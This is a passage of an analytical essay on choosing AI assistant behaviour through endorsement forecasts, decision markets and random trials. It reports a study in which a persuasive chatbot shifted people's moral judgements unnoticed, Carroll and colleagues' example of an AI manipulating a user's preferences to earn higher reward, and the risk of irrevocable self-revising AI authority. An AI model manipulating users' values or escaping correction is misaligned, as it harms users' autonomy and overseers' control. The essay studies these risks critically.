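Endorsement forecasts are also conditional, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but still rate the models below top superforecasters. The Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv for causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on real policies, but only on whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without the policy.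 Choosing between A and B would require a finer distinction, between endorsement forecasts of 0.80 and 0.75.

A few studies test forecasts of human values directly. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) gave models past answers from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, and asked them to predict later ones. On 16 questions, an older OpenAI model forecast 2024 answers from a 2010 baseline with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figure.

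A stricter test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey. Ghenis prompted it with the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, which had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, but the survey result was about 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error. The survey had moved mostly online in the meantime, which may explain part of the fall, but the model had extended a trend that didn't continue.

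Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found a similar weakness in newer models. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people in 40 countries had answered ten questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named a country but no date, the models placed the country fairly accurately, but their answers best matched surveys on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey barely helped.

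In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced only about half of the movement, with medians from 45% to 68%. In six other countries, values had moved one way and then back, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. These were all past surveys, and the models' training data probably included some of the results, so forecasting future changes should be harder.

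This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI assistants. A model whose information about public opinion is five years out of date would describe the views of people who had never used an assistant that books their travel. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) comes closer to the company's task because it also tests whether models can infer attitudes towards newly emerging social issues, but it still uses survey answers rather than judgements people make after experience.

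The evidence on causal effects is more encouraging. Ghenis cites a finding that GPT-4's predictions of the effects in social science experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual results. A correlation that high shows that the model can distinguish larger effects from smaller ones, but not that the predicted sizes are right or that the model could predict how people will feel after six months.

None of these studies tests reflective endorsement. To test it, researchers would have to ask a model, before a behaviour is adopted, how a panel would judge it after living with it and seeing its effects. They would then assign the behaviour at random and wait for the panel's verdicts. A trial with the 10,000 clients would do this. It should compare the model with a forecast of 0.75 for everyone and with a poll of people who have only read a description, since a model that can't beat those adds nothing.

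By the time the verdicts arrived, the company would probably have replaced the model. It could test the new one on the old questions, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such backtests are prone to leaks, because a newer model or its search tools may already contain the answers. The company has an advantage over public benchmarks because it owns the verdicts. It can withhold some from both publication and training and use them to test each new model.

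## What this allows when choosing what an AI should serve

The weighted draw depends on a promise that Chen and colleagues concede their hiring manager could not credibly make. They expect organisations to need a more credible mechanism before using such markets.

Whether people would believe an AI company depends on what the company is choosing. The table compares four decisions, ordered by how much is at stake.

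| Decision | Can the company draw an option at random? | Does the verdict arrive in time to matter? | Would forecasters believe the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the assistant answers one kind of request | Yes, separately for each user | Yes, often within weeks | Yes, because an auditor can count the draws |
| A default for all users | Yes, but drawing user by user misses the effects of universal adoption | Usually, if the company can switch back | Perhaps, if an outside body makes the draw |
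| The written principles of a model generation | Clause by clause at best | In time for the next generation | Probably not for a whole document |
| A permanent grant of authority to an AI | No | No | No |

### One kind of request

Suppose a user asks for help with a message to someone she has quarrelled with. The assistant can draft it at once or first ask what she hopes will happen. The company can give the reply it prefers to 95% of users and the other to 5%, then ask a panel from each group for a verdict a few weeks later. A short wait may be enough, since the people in Sharma and colleagues' data who regretted sending such messages often regretted it immediately. Because both replies get a verdict, the company can pay for every forecast in the ordinary way, without rescaling the payments.

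An outside auditor can also check that the company kept its promise. Out of 10,000 users, about 500 should get the less favoured reply, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the company quietly halved the share, the auditor would find about 250, far too few to be explained by chance.

A company that chooses once for everybody can't earn trust this way. If the less favoured option has a 5% chance, the company will usually keep its promise just by doing what it wanted to do anyway. At one such choice a year, it would take 14 years to reach an even chance that the draw had gone against it at least once.

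### A default for everyone

Whether the assistant asks first (A) or acts and then reports (B) also affects people who never use it, because they receive its messages. It therefore matters whether the company draws a default for each user, each region, or once for everybody.

Drawing an assistant for each user gives plenty of verdicts, but they may not show how people would judge an assistant that everyone used. Suppose B has a 0.85 chance of a yes when hardly any other assistants act unasked, and that chance falls steadily to 0.60 as more of them do, because people stop trusting one another's messages. A's chance is 0.80 throughout. In a trial on 5% of users, B's chance would be about 0.84, so honest forecasts about the trial would favour B. If the company then adopted B for everyone, the chance of a yes would be 0.60. A bigger trial would be closer to universal adoption but would spoil the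 comparison, because A's users would also receive messages that B's assistants sent unasked.

Choosing A or B at random for each region as a whole captures more of these effects, as long as people mostly write to others in the same region. But there are few regions. If the company divided 20 of them equally between A and B and took one verdict from each, the standard error of the difference would be about 19 percentage points, too large to detect a difference of five points. If it gave each region only a 5% chance of B, there would be a 36% chance that no region got B.

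As a compromise, the company could vary the share of users who get B. In the example, regions with shares of 5%, 25% and 50% would have chances of about 0.84, 0.79 and 0.73, so the company could see that B gets worse as it spreads. It would still have to assume that the trend continues above 50%, but trust might hold until three quarters of assistants acted unasked and then collapse.

Trials differ from full adoption in other ways. The company will probably watch a trial closely and fix mistakes quickly, and users who know that a trial will end may put up with more. Forecasters therefore need to know exactly what share of users will get each option, and where. They can also forecast universal adoption, but a market can reward those forecasts only if the company sometimes adopts an option universally.

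### Whether it is fair to assign people at random

Doctors usually defend random assignment in clinical trials by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. The weighted draw is harder to defend because it happens after the forecasts are in. The company would be giving some people an option it has just learned is probably worse.

Giving one user in 20 the worse option seems a small imposition when the forecasts are 0.80 and 0.75, and arguably a smaller one than giving everybody an untested default because a manager likes it. If the forecasts were 0.80 and 0.10, it would be hard to justify to the users who got the worse option, especially if the panel's likely objection was that the option harmed people.

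The company can reduce the problem by removing any option that might do serious harm before the market opens, and by letting users switch back at any time. Switching needn't ruin the verdict, since users who switch back stay on the panel. Asking for consent would be better still, but people who agree to a trial probably differ from those who refuse, and the company can't easily ask everyone who might receive a message from the assistant. A draw for a whole region gives residents even less say, so it seems to need the agreement of someone who can speak for them.

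### The principles of a model generation

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives an example of a question that written principles have to settle. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The principles could require the assistant to follow her latest request or to hold her to the earlier one.

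If the company can give the model different instructions for different users, it can test this clause the same way it tested the two replies about a quarrel. If the clause has to shape the model's training, the company needs to train two models. With ten disputed clauses and two wordings of each, there are 1,024 possible documents. The company could avoid testing them all by randomly choosing the wording of each clause independently, so that each wording reached about half the users. It would then learn how well each wording does on average, but much less about how particular clauses work together. That matters because a set of principles consists partly of rules about which principles take priority over others.

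The verdict would also come late. If a generation of models stays in service for a year and the panel needs six months, the company will probably be training the next generation by the time the panel decides. The company can still pay the forecasters and use the verdict for the next draft.

A random draw between whole documents seems much less credible. The company would have to tell its staff, customers and regulators that it had picked its model's principles at random and trained the model on ones it considered second best. People also rely on published principles to state what the company thinks is right, and a document chosen at random can't do that.

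### A permanent grant of authority

Now suppose the company is considering giving an AI irrevocable authority to revise its own principles. It shouldn't grant that authority on the basis of a random draw, and forecasters would know that it wouldn't.

The full-support theorem implies that such a market does not strictly reward any forecast about an option the company will certainly not take. A forecaster with good evidence that the grant has a 0.10 chance of endorsement expects to earn no more by reporting 0.10 than by reporting 0.90. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because a warning that works voids the forecaster's bet. If the company ignored the warning and made the grant, the AI might have some control over whether she gets paid.

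A one-in-a-million chance of making the grant wouldn't help, because few people would believe that the company would go through with it, or pay the enormous winnings, if the grant were selected.

The company can leave the permanent grant out of the market and still get honest forecasts about the other options, such as a one-year grant that a human board can end. But a favorable forecast for the one-year grant is weak evidence about the permanent one. Under the one-year grant, the AI may behave well because it can lose its authority, and users who dislike what it does can complain to someone with the power to stop it.

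Even an accurate forecast for the permanent grant would not show how long a mistake would last. The max rule would select a permanent grant with a 0.95 chance of a yes over a reversible policy with a 0.80 chance. The grant is less likely to be a mistake, at 5% rather than 20%, but nobody could correct it, whereas the company could correct a mistaken policy after the verdict.

### When adoption changes the judges

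So far the difficulty has been getting honest forecasts. But suppose the company can draw both A and B at random and its forecasters know everything about how people will respond. Living with an assistant may change what people want from one, so the verdict on each option can depend on which option the judges have lived with. For example:

| Panel | Chance that it endorses A | Chance that it endorses B |
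|---|---|---|
| People living under A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| People living under B | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A verdict comes from people living under the option the company adopted, so randomising which option is adopted gives a forecast of 0.9 for each. Both are correct causal forecasts, but they don't rank the options.

The company could also ask each panel about the option it hasn't lived with, which would reveal the other two numbers. If it gave the panels equal weight, A would average 0.75 and B 0.55. B would score higher only if B's users got more than 70% of the weight. They might deserve that much if people have to experience B to appreciate it, because A's users would be judging B in ignorance. But the table would be the same if B had made its users too dependent to imagine managing without it, and in that case their 0.9 should count for less.

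Some evidence suggests that AI systems can change the standards by which people judge. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made harsh judgements more lenient and lenient ones harsher, and the changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion.

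The sample was small and young. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. A bigger limitation for endorsement is that the chatbot was trying to persuade people about particular cases. The experiment shows that an AI can change people's moral judgements within a conversation, but not that an ordinary assistant does so while helping with a task such as booking trains.

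### "I'll be glad I did it"

A company that adopts whatever people will later endorse relies on a familiar kind of reasoning. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when it works. If she is choosing between seeing a film and working on a paper, knowing that she'll be glad tomorrow if she worked seems a good reason to work. But a fourteen-year-old girl might reason the same way about having a baby. She can predict that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference would be perfectly reasonable, but that the girl should still wait.

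One explanation is that the girl would be glad either way, since she would also love a child she had later. The two predictions would then cancel out, as the two 0.9s do. Harman thinks this explanation is incomplete, because people who expect to be glad either way tend to conclude that both choices are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not a reasonable choice.

Harman's own explanation is that love changes what it is reasonable to prefer. Once the child exists, his mother has a reason to prefer the life that includes him, even if she accepts that waiting would have been better overall. The girl doesn't have that reason yet. Harman therefore rejects the principle that a person should now prefer whatever she expects to reasonably prefer later, even if she will be just as well informed and as good a judge then.

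Measuring how glad people are doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would be intensely glad because she would love him, but if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent. Similarly, a company that measured enthusiasm instead of collecting yes-or-no verdicts might favour the assistant that people become most attached to.

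Harman still thinks that predicted gladness is usually some evidence that a choice is right. It stops being good evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A panel's gladness could have any of these problems. After six months with B, some users may be fond of it, and others may have arranged their work around it so that they can't picture themselves without it.

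Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, is more sceptical. She considers decisions that parents make for their children, which are closer to a company's choice for its users because the person choosing isn't the one who has to live with the result. In one of her cases, an old circus clown is grateful to his father for breaking his legs, because it gave him a comical walk. She argues that a prediction that someone will be glad of a choice can help justify it only alongside predictions of how they would feel in the other relevant futures.

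Howard's objection applies even when nobody becomes attached to anything. Someone who could work on a paper or see an old friend might be glad of either choice, so being glad she worked doesn't show that working was better. Harman would accept a prediction of gladness unless there was a reason to distrust it, whereas Howard would want a reason to trust it. Howard's standard seems safer for an AI company, because the company benefits from users' approval and can influence it.

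Comparing the futures doesn't settle the choice between A and B, though, because both are at 0.9. Howard also looks at how a preference forms. Following the philosopher Jon Elster, she distrusts preferences that people unconsciously adapt to a smaller set of options. The clown's father took away most of the other lives his son could have led, so the son's gratitude is hard to distinguish from making the best of things. The company can ask something similar about B. If users could easily go back to A and chose not to, their approval counts for more than if they had forgotten how to book their own travel.

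Predicted regret may be more useful than predicted gladness. Harman discusses the principle that a person should choose an option if she would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret the alternative. None of her cases is a counterexample to this principle, although she leaves open whether a case of reasonable aversion could be one. Suppose people living under B had only a 0.3 chance of endorsing it, while people living under A had a 0.9 chance of endorsing A. B's own users would then be rejecting it despite any attachment they had formed, and the company would have a good reason to choose A. Endorsement forecasts are probably more useful for identifying options people will reject than for ranking options they will accept.

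It may also help to ask people about more than their approval. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends relying on what mothers say about the value of pregnancy and parenthood, and considers the objection that their gladness about their own children makes this testimony unreliable. Before saying whether they endorsed an assistant, panel members could describe what it had done for them and what they had lost by using it. The company could also ask about the warning signs that Sharma and colleagues used to identify distorted values, such as feeling that an adopted value "didn't sit right" or feeling alienated from decisions made under the AI's influence. These signs may take time to appear, and people who never notice the change won't report them.

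### Whose preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* treats the same problem mathematically. In the usual model of an AI agent, one fixed reward function scores the results of its actions. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best under the reward functions for all the states of mind the person could reach.

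In the main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. The present Bob would never want this exposure, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once he became one he would always want it. The first exposure scores −100 by his present standards, and each later one scores 100 by his new standards. An AI that adds up the scores he gives at the time of each exposure will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

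Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the AI were introducing him to classical music, which he disliked at first and later loved, many would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that the story can change in this way while the mathematics stays the same, so the formal structure may not be enough to determine whose standards should count. The table for A and B has the same limitation.

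They compare eight possible objectives. Six of them correspond roughly to ways of choosing an AI's behaviour by endorsement:

| Whose judgement counts | A way to apply it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Ratings throughout the six months | The AI gains by changing her early so that she gives higher ratings later |
| Her final judgement | A verdict after six months | Any influence that ends in approval counts as success |
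| Her initial judgement | A vote before adoption | It can lock in opinions that she would have outgrown |
| The judgement she would have reached without the AI | A panel that never used the assistant | It gives up on the AI helping her to improve her judgement |
| One privileged judgement | A panel that somebody considers ideal | Somebody has to decide which judgement is right |
| All of them together | Adoption only if every possible judge would do at least as well as under the status quo | It often permits nothing new |

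One of the other two objectives forbids the AI from changing how people's preferences develop, which may leave it able to do almost nothing. The other stops it from looking ahead, but this doesn't prevent influence that immediately serves its objective, such as clickbait.

A verdict after six months is closest to the final judgement, which Carroll and colleagues consider especially open to manipulation because it ignores what people thought earlier. Letting the initial judgement decide may not prevent influence either. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet. An AI serving this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, but he then hates being a poet.

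Requiring agreement from every possible judge sounds safest. If the company currently uses A, though, the people living under A will block B, because they would endorse B with a chance of only 0.2. If it currently uses B, the people living under B will block A, which they rate at 0.6 against 0.9 for B. The rule therefore keeps whichever assistant the company started with. (This treats the chance of endorsement as a measure of how much each panel likes an option, which is only roughly true.)

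Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they use simple examples in which everyone's preferences are known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the ambiguity remains even with full knowledge. Likewise, better forecasts from a decision market would make the four numbers in the table more accurate but would not determine how to weigh them.

They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. They also note that their model can't directly represent a person's preferences about how her own preferences should change. Those preferences might settle some cases. For example, Bob might say in advance that he would welcome an AI that broadened his taste in music but object to one that isolated him from his friends.

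Kanwal and Tran propose one such preference, a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift what people want. They set a maximum for each step and another for the total over a period. The second maximum is needed because ten steps of seven percentage points each would raise the endorsement of B from 0.2 to 0.9, though no single step would look alarming. Such limits could also block good teaching, which changes people a great deal. Kanwal and Tran are mainly concerned about shifts that the system drives and that leave people worse off, but someone still has to judge what counts as worse.

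*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses on whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the system, rather than on whether they get what they appear to want. The company can check some of these conditions without deciding which panel is right. For example, it can test whether people who have used B for six months can still do without it. These conditions don't rank two assistants that both meet them, but they give the company a reason to reject one that wins approval by making itself hard to leave.

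For choices that are easy to reverse, the company can also find judges who know both options. It could give some users A for three months and then B, and give others the reverse order. If both groups preferred the same assistant, that would be better evidence than either 0.9. If each group preferred whichever assistant it had used last, the result would mostly measure habituation.

### Which decisions to put to a market

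These results suggest a procedure for a company deciding what its AI should serve:

1. **Decide whose judgement counts before asking for forecasts.** The company should say whether people who haven't lived with an option get a vote, and how much change in the judges it will accept. If it waits until it has seen the forecasts, it can choose the weights that favour its preferred option. It probably shouldn't make this decision alone, given how unpopular it was with survey respondents to leave a powerful AI's instructions to its maker.
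2. **Remove any option that the company would refuse to adopt after a random draw.** Forecasters can still give their opinions about it, but the company shouldn't treat a price as evidence.
3. **Use a market for repeated, reversible choices.** The reply to a user who has quarrelled with someone is a good example. Where each option can go to a separate group of users, the company can score every forecast. Where it has to choose one option for a whole client or region, it needs the weighted draw.
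4. **Introduce a default for all users in steps.** The company can raise the share of users who get B, with a new market and a new verdict at each step. It should keep some regions on A throughout, so that it can measure how far B's users have moved in total, and it should make sure that everyone can still go back.
5. **Test the clauses of a document that it can vary separately.** It should settle the rest, including which principles take priority, by argument and public consultation, and use earlier verdicts as evidence.
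6. **Replace permanent authority with authority that expires.** A market can then forecast whether people would endorse another limited term, provided that the company would really let a draw decide between renewing it and letting it lapse. If there is no acceptable way to make the authority temporary, the decision belongs with a public body that can refuse it and has to answer for the result.
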